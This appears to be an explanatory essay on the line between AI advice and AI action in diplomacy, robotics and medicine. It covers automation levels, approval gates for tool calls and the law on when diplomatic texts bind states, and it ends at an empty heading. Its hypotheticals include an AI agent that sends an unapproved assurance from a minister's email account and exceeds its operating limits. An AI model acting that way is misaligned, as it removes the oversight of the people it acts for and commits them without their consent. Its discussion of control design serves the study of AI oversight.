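# Where AI Advice Ends and Action Begins in Diplomacy, Robotics and Medicine

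## Drafts, recommendations, decisions and actions

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can prepare something for a person to decide on, such as a suggested dose for a doctor to review, or it can act itself, for example by sending the prescription to the pharmacy. Between the 1970s and 2000, engineers of remote-controlled vehicles and aircraft worked out much of the vocabulary for this distinction.

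The question of where advice ends and action begins became more pressing once developers began to connect language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to mail servers, databases, payment systems and machines. *Right-to-Act* (2026), which proposes a safeguard for such systems, lists actions that a model's output may trigger, including fund transfers, account restrictions, database operations and infrastructure changes.

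The line between advice and action falls in different places in diplomacy, robotics and medicine. In diplomacy, a text may itself be the act, because a government's words can bind it. In robotics, a plan has no effect until the robot's motors turn. In medicine, a prescription is a step between forming an opinion about a patient and the patient receiving a drug.

### The terms, and three cases

A *recommendation* is an output that proposes a course of action and has no effect until someone adopts it. A *draft* is a recommendation in finished form, such as a letter that someone can adopt just by sending it. A *decision* is the choice of one course of action by a person or system with the authority to carry it out. *Execution* is the step that carries it out, and the *effect* is the resulting change in the world. The *point of commitment* is the step after which an effect follows without further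 human choice, or after which nobody can withdraw the action without loss.

| | Reply to a diplomatic protest | Robot arm reaching into a bin | Renewal of a blood-pressure drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Software drafts an answer to a neighbour's complaint about a patrol boat | Vision software picks out one part and proposes a grip | Software reads recent measurements and proposes the same dose for 90 days |
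| Decision | An official with authority over the matter settles the wording | An operator, or the control program, selects that grip | A clinician, or a program with authority to renew, agrees |
| Execution | The ministry sends the note | The motors move the arm | The order goes to the pharmacy |
| Effect | The other government holds a statement of the state's position | The part leaves the bin, or the gripper hits something | The patient takes the tablets |
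| Usual point of commitment | Delivery | The moment after which braking comes too late | Dispensing |

The last row shows that execution and commitment can happen at different times. The ministry can send a second note withdrawing the first, but the other government has already read the first and may quote it. A prescription is easier to reverse, because the clinician can telephone to cancel it, and a pharmacist who checks the order before filling it makes a further human choice. If the pharmacy drops that check and fills orders automatically, commitment moves earlier, to the moment the order is sent, even though the software that proposed the renewal has not changed. The robotic arm may pass the point of no return a fraction of a second after it starts moving.

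Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in much the same way. Prediction comes first because an estimate that a patient's blood pressure will rise is not yet advice to act. They present these terms as their own working vocabulary rather than an established taxonomy, and usage varies from field to field. They separate the terms for a practical reason. Classical data security controls who may read a record, but a system that acts also needs what they call action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them at the moment it acts.

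*Voice Agents* (2026), which deals with systems that take spoken instructions, puts commitment earlier than the table does. It places the "commitment boundary" inside the software, at the point where an interpretation enters lasting memory, shapes a plan or becomes a request that is eligible for execution. A pause is evidence that a caller has stopped speaking, but not that the system has interpreted the caller's words reliably enough for anything to depend on them. The earlier boundary matters because if the software mishears the name of a drug and writes it into the patient's record, every later recommendation may start from the wrong drug, even though no action has yet been taken outside the software.

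We can use these terms to classify whole systems. The outputs of an *advisory system* take effect only if a person decides to act on them, while those of an *acting system* take effect without a person approving each one.

### Two scales of automation

The best-known attempt to grade what lies between full human control and full automation comes from undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, in tasks such as searching for objects and recovering them. Their ten levels of automation, in roughly the form that later writers use, are these:

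1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
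9. The computer acts, and informs the person only when its own program selects the case for reporting.
10. The computer selects and acts without reference to the person.

Advice ends and action begins between levels 5 and 6. Level 5 has an *approval step*, meaning a person must agree before the system acts. At level 6, the system acts unless somebody objects, so an official who does not respond before the veto period ends has in effect consented. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards.

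Air traffic control is one example of how engineers used the scale. An article at SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, described a debate about levels, not a binary choice, in the long dispute over whether controllers and pilots should stay "in the loop" or supervise automation. It placed the decision aids then appearing at controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5. That is correct, but all of those aids are on the advisory side of the break between levels 5 and 6. Moving from level 3 to level 4 changes how much help the controller gets, but at level 6 an instruction can go out without her approval.

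The ten levels also run sensing, analysis, choice and action together on one line. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected. In the same year Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a finer model. It divides a task into four stages:

- *Information acquisition* is the gathering of data, by sensors or by search.
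- *Information analysis* draws inferences from the data, such as a trend or a forecast.
- *Decision selection* picks one course of action from those available.
- *Action implementation* carries it out.

Each stage can be automated to a different degree, from not at all to completely. The framework was meant to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It assumes that automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing their work.

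A system can therefore be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another. An operator might watch the bin on a screen and tap the part she wants, after which the arm works out a path, closes its gripper and lifts. The person does all of the decision selection, and the machine does nearly all of the implementation. A ministry's drafting tool can be the opposite. It collects every earlier note about the disputed waters, compares them and produces a single proposed reply, then a clerk prints the approved text and drives it to the embassy. The renewal software may do the first two stages alone, wait at level 5 for the clinician's agreement, and then send the order automatically. Averaging over the four stages would make these three systems look alike and hide what matters most for safety, which is whether the system can act before a person chooses the action.

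The choice of stage also affects how well people and machines perform together. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which people ran a dynamic control task with different parts of the work automated. When the person and the system generated options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone. When the system took over the selection among options, operators had a lighter workload and a better grasp of the situation, though performance improved only slightly. Because a laboratory control task differs from hospital work, the result should not decide how to design a prescribing tool. But it is evidence that a person and a machine working on the same stage do not always outperform one of them working alone.

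### In, on and over the loop

Policy documents usually describe human control with a simpler image, a loop in which a system senses, decides, acts and senses again. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot execute an action until a person approves it. A human is *on the loop* when the system executes actions on its own while a person watches and can intervene. *Over the loop* is the least settled of the three phrases. It usually means that a person sets the goals and the *operating limits*, reviews results from time to time and can withdraw the system, but does not follow individual actions. Operating limits are bounds that people set in advance and within which the system may act without case-by-case approval, such as a maximum speed, a dose range, a list of drugs or a list of permitted recipients.

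The operator who confirms every grip of the robot arm is in the loop. A supervisor with a stop button is on the loop. The engineer who set the arm's top speed last month and reviews the damage figures every Friday is over the loop.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, illustrate the first two arrangements with examples from clinical trials. Software that screens candidates for a trial has a human in the loop, because a researcher reviews its selections against each person's health, history and other medicines. Software that processes reports of non-serious side effects has a human on the loop, because it handles most reports by itself and flags those it cannot interpret or whose seriousness or cause is in doubt. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend this lighter supervision only for low-risk work. Even there, the person sees mainly what the software flags, so a serious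 reaction that the software confidently files as non-serious may go unreviewed.

Their third category is "human in command", which gives people ultimate authority over a system even where it operates autonomously. In their example, software predicts safety risks in a trial and a researcher approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. In practice, this researcher does the same job as the one who reviews the candidates. "In command" describes who holds authority, while "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe when a person can step in, so the same researcher can be both in command and in the loop. The phrases are useful shorthand, but for any particular system it is safer to ask when the person can step in relative to the point of commitment.

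### How a model's text becomes an act

A language model produces text and nothing else. For the text to send a note or move an arm, other software has to treat it as an instruction. In the case of the drug renewal the steps run like this:

1. Along with the user's request, the surrounding software gives the model a description of the available tools: the name of each, its purpose and the details it needs.
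2. The model writes a structured request in a fixed format, something like `renew_prescription(patient=4471, drug="amlodipine", dose_mg=5, days=90)`. This is still only text, and deleting it costs nothing.
3. The surrounding software reads the request and checks its form. The tool must exist, the dose must be a number and the patient number must match a record.
4. The software checks permission. It may refuse the request, let it through or hold it for a person.
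5. If the request passes, the software runs the tool. The tool has the credentials for the pharmacy network, which the model itself need not have, and it transmits the order.
6. The tool's reply comes back to the model as more text, and the model continues from there.

The tool would be a mail gateway for the diplomatic note and a motor controller for the arm. *Voice Agents* cautions that selecting a tool is not the same as running it, and that running it is no evidence that the intended change took place. When the pharmacy network replies that it accepted an order, the order has arrived, but the patient may still have no tablets.

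Most of the control happens in step 4. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate with three parts. Deny rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules then pass low-risk actions without human approval, and a person reviews whatever remains. The designer sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. The gate is meant to avoid both too many prompts, which lead people to click "approve" by reflex, and too few, which let the system do irreversible damage. However, coarse categories block safe actions, and fine ones need constant maintenance.

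*Faramesh* (2026) describes a stricter version of the gate. The gate first converts each proposed action into a standard form, so that differently worded requests for the same action are represented identically. It then applies a formal test, and only actions that pass may have an external effect. The model can still reason about an action that fails.

An approval step can still let the wrong action through. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that software builds an action in several stages, and the final version may differ from the one somebody approved. Evidence may also expire in the meantime, or a new policy may replace the old one. For example, a legal adviser clears the third draft of a note, a colleague then softens one paragraph, and the fourth draft is sent under the third draft's clearance. Or a clinician approves a prescription renewal on Monday, and a blood test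 comes back abnormal on Tuesday. Neither approval covers what the system then executes. A sound approval must therefore apply to the exact final action and lapse when the facts behind it change.

*Never the Number* (2026) goes further and holds that a component capable of making things up may influence which action a system proposes, but never which action it executes. This rule is hard to satisfy literally, because the person approving the action often sees only the model's proposal, so the model has influenced the outcome. The two requirements behind the rule are workable. The software must refuse a request it does not support rather than improvise a similar one, and each confirmed intention must map to exactly one effect. "Renew at the same dose" would then produce the same order every time, whatever text the model had written around it.

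*Right-to-Act* argues that validation starts too late in the usual sequence, in which a system decides, software validates the decision, and execution follows. It proposes that designers first ask whether a given decision should exist as an executable event at all. A deny rule could partly serve this purpose, but the question is still useful for a foreign ministry, where it may be prudent not to connect a drafting tool to the mail gateway.

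So nobody can tell from a language model alone whether it is advisory or acting. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a permission setting with five tiers, from a default that asks the user about everything dangerous to a mode with no permission checks. The same model can run in both modes. Similarly, a model that writes the renewal request above is part of an advisory system if the request waits for a clinician's approval, but part of an acting system if the software forwards it without that approval, as a pilot programme in Utah has allowed for some renewals.

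A recommendation may also go to another program. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) examines recommender systems whose suggestions go to software agents that shop or choose on a person's behalf, and it sets out a spectrum of delegation. An agent might buy a six-dollar pack of batteries alone, because a mistake costs little and is easy to reverse, while medical treatment or the purchase of a house needs human oversight. In the wide range between these, agents narrow the options and handle routine steps, and a person makes the choices that depend on risk or personal values. Sending recommendations to software complicates the label "advisory". A dosing program that only recommends is harmless by itself if a doctor reads its output. If it is connected to a second program that adopts every recommendation, the two together form a system that acts, even though the first program's developer can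 truthfully describe it as advice.

### Review before the effect and after it

Oversight depends on the difference because a reviewer can prevent an effect before the point of commitment, but afterwards she can only correct it or compensate for it. A correct figure can replace a wrong one in a report, as *Never the Number* observes, but an executed action has already happened. The ministry can apologise for a note, the hospital can call the patient back and the warehouse can pay for the broken part, though each is a new act with its own drawbacks.

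The same holds for software that monitors other software. *Faramesh* classes tools that only record what an agent did as advisory, since they cannot block anything. The paper promotes a rival design, and it undersells records, which investigators need to find a fault and keep it from recurring. But a record comes too late for the first patient who receives the wrong dose. Review before an action does not guarantee a real check either, because a reviewer who approves by reflex prevents no more errors than a log does.

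## When a diplomatic text binds a state

An official can delete a draft, but the same text can bind her state once her minister signs or sends it. Foreign ministries already use language models to write such drafts, so it matters exactly when a draft becomes binding.

Under international law, whether a text binds a state depends mainly on who issued it and whether the state showed an intention to bind itself. For treaties, states settle both points through a series of formal steps, but a letter, speech or conversation can bind a state just as firmly without any fixed procedure.

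### From draft to treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the main rules. It entered into force on 27 January 1980 and has 119 parties, and courts apply much of it to other states as customary law. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". That phrase comes from the *Draft articles on the law of treaties* (1966) by the International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts for developing international law. Governments based their negotiations on this draft. A document's title therefore does little to settle whether it is a treaty, since a "memorandum" can be one and a "convention" can fail to be.

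Suppose the two governments quarrelling over a patrol boat decide to fix their fishing limits by treaty. Under Article 7, each government's negotiator ordinarily presents *full powers*, a document in which the state names the person who may negotiate, authenticate or consent to a text on its behalf. The governments can do without the document if their practice or the circumstances show that they meant to. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers never need it. An ambassador can adopt the text of a treaty with her host country without full powers, but her office alone does not entitle her to bind her state to it. At this stage each government can still change its instructions, replace its negotiator or walk out.

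Under Article 8, an act by someone without authority, such as a junior official who signs in the minister's absence, has no legal effect unless the state afterwards confirms it. The state should still disown the signature quickly, because it may confirm the act by conduct if it starts to rely on the treaty. An authorised representative who disobeys orders is a bigger problem, because under Article 47 the state can invoke a special restriction on his authority only if it told the other negotiating states about the restriction before he gave consent.

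When the wording is ready, the negotiators authenticate it, fixing it as the correct and final text. Article 10 lets them agree on a procedure for this. If they don't, they sign the text, sign it *ad referendum* (subject to their governments' confirmation) or initial it. Authentication guards against clearing one version and sending out another, which also happens in software approvals. Once the text is authenticated, neither government can alter a clause on its own, but each can still reject the whole treaty. Initialling normally only authenticates a text, but under Article 12 initials count as a signature if the negotiating states agreed that they would.

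A state must then consent to be bound. Article 11 allows signature, an exchange of instruments, ratification and several other means, and the states choose among them. Under Article 12, signature alone is enough if the treaty provides for it, if the negotiating states otherwise agreed on it, or if the state showed that intention in its representative's full powers or during the talks. Article 13 covers treaties made by exchanging documents, often one letter that proposes terms and another that accepts them. A ministry that drafts with software should take particular care here, because each half of the treaty looks like ordinary correspondence.

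When the states have chosen ratification, a state consents to be bound under Article 14 only once it formally confirms the treaty to the others, usually after a vote in its parliament. Until then, its government can decline to ratify without giving a reason. Afterwards, the state can leave only as the treaty permits, with the agreement of the other parties, or on a few narrow grounds in the Convention.

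A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it already has a limited duty under Article 18 not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. If the two governments sign a treaty to share a fish stock, neither may send out its fleet to empty the waters before ratifying. A signatory can end this duty by making clear that it will not become a party, as the United States did in 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court. A state that has ratified has given consent that it cannot withdraw at will, and it cannot end the interim duty in this way while it waits for the treaty to enter into force. That duty does end if entry into force is unduly delayed.

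### Promises outside a treaty

The Convention covers only written agreements, but it does not change the legal force of spoken ones. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, bound his country with a spoken reply. Denmark wanted other governments to recognise its sovereignty over all of Greenland, and Norway wanted Spitsbergen. On 14 July the Danish envoy in Christiania, now Oslo, told Ihlen that Denmark had no reason to oppose Norway's wishes over Spitsbergen and was confident Norway would make no difficulties over Greenland. Ihlen replied that his government would examine the question. On 22 July he told the envoy that Norway would not make any difficulties, and he recorded the answer in a one-sentence minute. Norway refused to confirm the answer in writing in 1921, and in 1931 it proclaimed the occupation of part of Greenland's east coast.

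Denmark sued and won by twelve votes to two. In *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), the Permanent Court of International Justice found that Denmark already held title to the coast and that Ihlen's second answer obliged Norway not to contest it. The judges considered it "beyond all dispute" that such a reply binds the country when its foreign minister gives it to a foreign diplomat, on his government's behalf, on a matter within his province. Ihlen's first answer, on 14 July, had not committed Norway to anything. The two replies differ by only a few words, and a drafting tool designed to sound helpful could easily turn the first into the second.

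Norway objected that Denmark had not mentioned its plan to extend its state trading monopoly to all of Greenland, which would shut out Norwegian hunters and fishermen. It argued that Ihlen, its foreign minister, would have refused Denmark's request if the government had known. The Court answered that Norway could have foreseen the plan, since the United States had received a similar request in 1915 and understood what it implied. Even Dionisio Anzilotti, one of the two dissenting judges, agreed that a foreign minister's statements of this kind bind his state. In his view, Denmark did not have to check whether Norway's constitution allowed the reply, because Ihlen had to obtain any necessary consent before replying.

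Denmark had at least asked Norway for something. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, France bound itself with statements that no one had accepted. It had exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia since 1966, and in 1973 Australia and New Zealand took it to court. France did not appear. In 1974, however, its officials made a series of public and diplomatic statements:

- On 8 June the president's office announced that France would be in a position to move to underground tests after that summer's series.
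- On 10 June the French embassy wrote to New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events".
- On 1 July the president repeated the news in a letter to New Zealand's prime minister.
- On 25 July he told a press conference that he had made it clear that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last.
- On 16 August the defence minister said on television that the government had done its best to make it so.
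- On 25 September the foreign minister told the United Nations General Assembly that France had taken steps to test underground from the following year.
- On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone remarked that he had left out "in the normal course of events", he agreed that he had.

Neither Australia nor New Zealand believed that France had made it a promise. The International Court of Justice (1974) judgment in Australia's case records the Australian attorney-general's view that the June announcement was no "firm, explicit and binding undertaking". On 1 November, New Zealand's prime minister denied that any French statement amounted to an assurance. Yet the International Court of Justice (1974) found in New Zealand's case, by nine votes to six, that France had bound itself and that the dispute had therefore disappeared.

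According to the judgment, a public declaration binds a state if the state intends to be bound by it. The declaration can be spoken or written, and nobody has to accept it, reply to it or give anything in return. Because of his office, the French president's public statements were acts of the state, and the judges considered them together with his ministers' statements. They based the obligation on good faith. France had to assume that other governments might rely on what it said, so it was not free to change its mind arbitrarily.

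The finding on intention is the judgment's weakest part. France had always maintained that its tests broke no rule, and none of its officials had said that France was assuming a legal duty. The Court said that statements limiting a state's freedom should be read restrictively, yet it found a permanent obligation in statements made at press conferences. It did confine the obligation to the words France had used in public. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case, and the Court refused because its earlier judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

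Drawing on these rulings and on state practice, the International Law Commission (2006) adopted ten guiding principles on unilateral declarations. They are not a treaty, but they give a compact account of the law:

- *Authority.* Only someone with the power to bind the state can do so by declaration. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that power by virtue of their office. Other representatives may have it within their own fields.
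- *Form.* The declaration may be oral or written, and the state may address it to the whole world or to a single government.
- *Content.* It creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific. If their scope is in doubt, the narrower reading prevails.
- *Revocation.* The state cannot withdraw the declaration arbitrarily. What matters is any term in it about withdrawal, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

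The Commission's examples show that domestic law may do little to help a government afterwards. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was void under Colombian law because he lacked the authority to make such a commitment, but Colombia has not challenged its validity internationally. In a 1988 speech, the King of Jordan gave up his country's claims to the West Bank. Some people thought he had exceeded his constitutional powers, though later domestic acts confirmed the decision.

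Courts do not treat every official statement as a binding commitment. In 1975 Mali's president told a journalist that his government would accept a border commission's decision even if it drew the line through Bamako, the capital. In 1986 a chamber of the International Court of Justice declined to treat this as a commitment, partly because Mali and its neighbour could have made a formal agreement. In 2006 the Court accepted that a justice minister may bind a state on matters within her field. But it held that Rwanda's justice minister had spoken too vaguely to bind the country when she said it would withdraw its reservations to human rights treaties.

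### Minutes as an agreement

States also disagree about whether a document they have both signed is binding. In 1987 Qatar and Bahrain exchanged letters with the King of Saudi Arabia about sending their dispute over islands and a sea boundary to the International Court of Justice. In 1990 the three countries' foreign ministers signed a document at Doha headed "Minutes" (Rosenne, 2003, *A Delimitation Dispute between Qatar and Bahrain*). It gave Saudi mediation until May 1991, after which the parties could go to the Court. Qatar did so that July. Bahrain's foreign minister protested that he had signed only a record of a political understanding, and that under Bahrain's constitution his signature alone could not commit the country on a territorial matter.

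In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice held by fifteen votes to one that the letters and the Minutes were international agreements. The Minutes listed commitments that the governments had accepted, rather than only recording a discussion, so the judges saw no need to consider what either minister had privately intended. Bahrain's minister could not sign such a text and later say that he had meant something weaker.

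The parties' intention to be bound still matters, as a recent case with the opposite result shows. Gabon claimed three small islands under a "convention" on land and sea frontiers that it and Equatorial Guinea had signed at Bata in 1974. The International Court of Justice (2025) found by fourteen votes to one that the document was not a treaty with the force of law. The law firm Fietta, in *The ICJ rules on land and maritime dispute*, quotes the Court's premise that a treaty requires the parties to intend to be legally bound. According to allAfrica's *ICJ Backs Equatorial Guinea in Gabon Islands Dispute*, counsel for Equatorial Guinea had called the document "a photocopy of a photocopy" whose original nobody could find, and said that no one had mentioned or relied on it for three decades.

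The two rulings are consistent if intention means what the text, the circumstances and the states' later conduct show. A minister's private thoughts when he signs hardly matter. This is the most important point in the case law for software-written texts, because a reader abroad sees only the text and the conduct.

### A minister signs an unread draft

No known court ruling concerns a declaration issued by an AI system, so the next three cases are hypothetical. In the simplest case, software drafts a fisheries agreement that takes effect on signature, and the foreign minister signs it without reading it.

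Settled law covers nearly all of this case. The minister needs no full powers, and his signature expresses the state's consent. The Convention contains no rule about authorship, so who or what wrote the draft doesn't matter. After *Qatar v. Bahrain*, explaining that he had meant to agree to something else would not release the state from the agreement.

His government might plead error, but Article 48 allows this only if the error concerns a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist when it concluded the treaty, and that formed an essential basis of its consent. The plea fails if the state contributed to the error by its own conduct, or if the circumstances should have alerted it to a possible error. An error only in the wording does not affect the treaty's validity, and the parties correct the text under Article 79.

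The outcome thus depends on what the software got wrong:

- Both sides agreed on a limit of 21 nautical miles and the software typed 12. This is a slip in the wording, and the two governments correct it.
- The software proposed 12 miles, the other side accepted in good faith, and the minister never noticed. His mistake concerns the terms of the deal, so Article 48 probably does not apply. If a court did apply it, his failure to read the text would count as contributing to the error.
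- The software invented a survey showing that the fish stock had recovered, and the minister agreed because of it. The error is now one of fact and may well be essential, but his own ministry produced it.
- The other government's software invented the survey. The minister's state has a much better claim, provided that nothing should have made it suspicious. If the other side knew that the survey was false, Article 49, on fraud, applies as well.

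Only the first of these answers is close to certain. The rest apply an old rule to new facts, though older cases support them. In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case of 1962, Thailand argued that it had accepted a map because it wrongly believed the border on it followed the watershed. The Court rejected this argument and held that a party cannot rely on an error it could have avoided. A government that signs a language model's draft without checking the facts would struggle to show that it could not have avoided the error, since these models are well known for generating false information.

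A state can seldom escape a treaty by arguing that signing it violated its own constitution. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a breach of domestic rules on who may conclude treaties invalidates a state's consent only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. Nigeria argued that its head of state's signature on a 1975 boundary declaration with Cameroon needed further approval at home, but the International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2002. A ratification clause protects a state better because its government can read the agreement after signing and decline to ratify it.

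### An agent sends an assurance

Suppose a neighbouring government asks whether patrol boats will stay out of disputed waters during the fishing season. An AI agent with access to the foreign minister's email account replies that they will, and nobody at the ministry sees the message before it goes out.

If the minister had typed the answer himself, it would very probably bind his state. Like Ihlen, he would have been giving a definite reply to a diplomatic request on a matter within his province. Under settled law, a declaration binds a state only if it comes from an authority with the power to make it. Software holds no office, so the open question is whether the minister "made" this declaration.

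The argument against treating the message as a binding promise is that no person with authority chose to give the assurance, so the state never intended to be bound. On this view, the message is like the junior official's signature under Article 8 and has no legal effect until the state confirms it. The argument for treating it as binding is that the neighbour received a clear answer from the right account, and courts infer intention from such outward signs. Ministers have always worked through secretaries and standing instructions, and the government made the agent appear to have authority by giving it the minister's credentials.

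Whether the message binds the state probably depends on what the minister allowed the agent to do. If the agent answered the request along lines he had agreed to, the message is his own act, much like a letter his secretary sends on his instructions. If someone broke into the account and set the agent to work, the message is closer to a forgery and should not bind anyone.

The hard case lies between these, where the agent is allowed to send letters but exceeds its operating limits. Under Article 47, a state cannot rely on restrictions that it kept secret, which by analogy favours the neighbour. But the Article concerns a treaty representative, and a court might refuse to extend it to a mail program. The neighbour's position would also be weaker if it knew that the ministry answered mail automatically.

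The ministry's response could decide whether the message binds the state. If the ministry disowns the message within the hour, the neighbour will hardly have relied on it. But a court could treat silence as confirmation if the ministry says nothing for a month while the neighbour sends out its fishing fleet. The International Law Commission noted that even silence can bind a state in certain situations, if others reasonably rely on it.

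Whether a text binds a state is a separate question from whether the state must answer for an unauthorised official act. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's own, even if the organ exceeds its authority or ignores instructions, as long as it acts in its official capacity. A police officer who beats a foreign prisoner against orders can therefore make his state responsible.

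An unauthorised promise does not always bind the state. The Commission's commentary expressly separates the rules on attributing conduct, which determine whether a state is responsible for breaking an obligation it already has, from the rules on who may enter into commitments, which determine whether it has taken on a new one. So the agent's assurance might not bind the state as a promise but still have legal consequences, for example if the message disclosed information that a treaty required the ministry to keep secret. Software is not a state organ, but the foreign ministry is, and its officials chose to connect the agent, so it takes only a small inference to treat the disclosure as the ministry's own conduct.

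### A draft leaks

In the last case, the software drafts an offer to share the disputed waters equally, and a newspaper prints it before any official approves it.

A leaked draft almost certainly binds nobody. No one with authority issued the text, and failing to keep files secure does not show that a state intends to be bound. In the *Nuclear Tests* judgment, the International Court of Justice repeated an older rule that it cannot take into account proposals made in direct negotiations that did not lead to complete agreement. A draft that was never presented in negotiations should have at least as much protection.

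The danger is that the foreign minister's reply to the press could bind the state. If he says that the document sets out the government's policy and that the government will keep to it, he has made a declaration of his own, and the leaked draft provides the clear and specific terms it would otherwise lack. If he says that officials prepare many options and the government has adopted none of them, he adds nothing that could bind the state. Either way, the neighbour now knows how much the ministry was prepared to consider giving up.

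### Effects without obligation

A text can change what other states do even if it imposes no obligation on them. On 28 September 1945, President Truman proclaimed that the United States regarded the resources of the continental shelf off its coasts as under its jurisdiction and control. The Commission's principles confirm that a state cannot impose obligations on others without their consent. But other governments, including Mexico's, soon made similar claims, and in 1958 states wrote the doctrine into a convention on the continental shelf. The International Court of Justice later described the proclamation as the starting point of the law on the subject.

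Other governments may give a statement less weight than its author hoped. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the Security Council made statements to the Conference on Disarmament about their nuclear weapons. States without such weapons doubted that the statements were binding, and the International Law Commission thought the wording justified their scepticism.

Legal force is a poor measure of how much care a draft needs. A ministry could send a neighbouring state a note that software wrote and nobody approved, warning that the navy will fire on boats that cross a certain line. The note may create no legal obligation, and the ministry can disown it the same afternoon, but the neighbour may already have sent warships to escort its fishing fleet.

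## AI in foreign ministries and in simulated crises

Diplomats now use language models mostly for work that stays inside the ministry. The models summarise, translate and draft, and a person decides whether to send the text out. The US State Department also wants software that completes tasks for its staff, and Singapore's foreign minister has built an assistant that can send email. Researchers have given models much more freedom in simulations, where they play heads of state and choose their own actions, from a protest to a nuclear attack.

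### StateChat and the plan for agents

In May 2024 the State Department began a project to bring generative AI to its staff, with $18.2 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for new computer systems across the federal government. One of the project's main targets was the diplomatic cable, the formal report that an embassy sends home. According to the fund's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*, the department produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, and its staff had to sift through news reports, trade analyses and correspondence to write them.

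The department launched its chatbot, StateChat, later in 2024. Staff use it to translate and summarise documents, write drafts, and search the department's foreign affairs manual. An officer moving to Conakry, Guinea, can ask how to take her cat, and StateChat will list the relevant passages. By September 2025, between 45,000 and 50,000 of the department's 80,000 staff were using it.

The Technology Modernization Fund's later account, *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, puts the number of users at 62,000 and claims large time savings, but its figures are hard to reconcile. By their own estimate, users saved an average of two hours a week, which would come to 124,000 hours a week for 62,000 people. The fund counts 20,000 hours a week across the most common uses, or about a million a year, yet projects nearly two million for 2026. None of these figures measures whether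 the cables improved.

StateChat is advisory in nearly all these uses. In June 2025, however, the department told staff in a cable that StateChat would pick the foreign service officers for its selection boards, the panels that decide on promotions (first reported in Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI*, 2025). Picking panel members is closer to making a decision than drafting a cable is, but how close depends on whether officials can change the list and whether they ever do so.

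The State Department's plan for agents is more ambitious. On 17 September 2025 Kelly Fletcher, the department's chief information officer, said it was looking at "AI agents that will take actions for humans". Government Executive's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks* (2025) reports that she wanted the chatbot to tell her how much leave she had and then file the leave slip, which is in a different system. Filing the slip goes beyond giving information to taking action, though a wrong leave slip is easy to correct.

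Two weeks later the department released a data and AI strategy with a wider list. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, reports that it included agents for administrative work, crisis response and oversight of foreign aid. Even "crisis response" is too broad to be one category, because it would cover both an agent that collects embassy phone numbers during an earthquake and one that orders an evacuation, and only the second could send people down the wrong road.

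So far these agents are mostly plans. In early 2026 Fletcher said the State Department was going to roll out agentic AI, but FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’* noted that the department's 2025 inventory of AI uses did not explicitly list any agentic tools. FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026) reported that Amy Ritualo, the acting chief data and AI officer, told an audience on 14 April 2026 that the department was "at an exploration stage". A month later another official said the department was exploring agents that sort malware.

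Fletcher also said she wanted to "slap AI agents on top of older systems" to buy time before replacing them. This is a sensible way to save money, but an older system designed for human employees may be unable to distinguish an employee from her agent, so the department would have to build any approval step into the agent itself.

Individual diplomats have adopted AI faster than the department. *Leading from the Edge*, a Foreign Service Journal article by Kruchoski, a former senior official at the department, describes an officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major policy speech, condense the cable traffic and draft strategic recommendations. Several days of work took her an afternoon. Kruchoski says that the tools he describes "are not for high-stakes use". That is true of most of his examples, such as onboarding guides and job descriptions, but strategic recommendations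 about a major speech seem borderline. He also warns that when official tools are slow to arrive, staff turn to consumer accounts on their own devices, where the ministry cannot enforce any approval step.

Other ministries use similar arrangements for routine consular work. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) describes a British Foreign Office tool that drafts replies to emails about lost passports and marriage documents for officers to approve or edit. In 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson, Victoria Shi, to deliver official consular statements. If an official has cleared the words, the avatar changes only how they are delivered, though it may look like a bigger step than a drafted email.

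### A foreign minister's assistant

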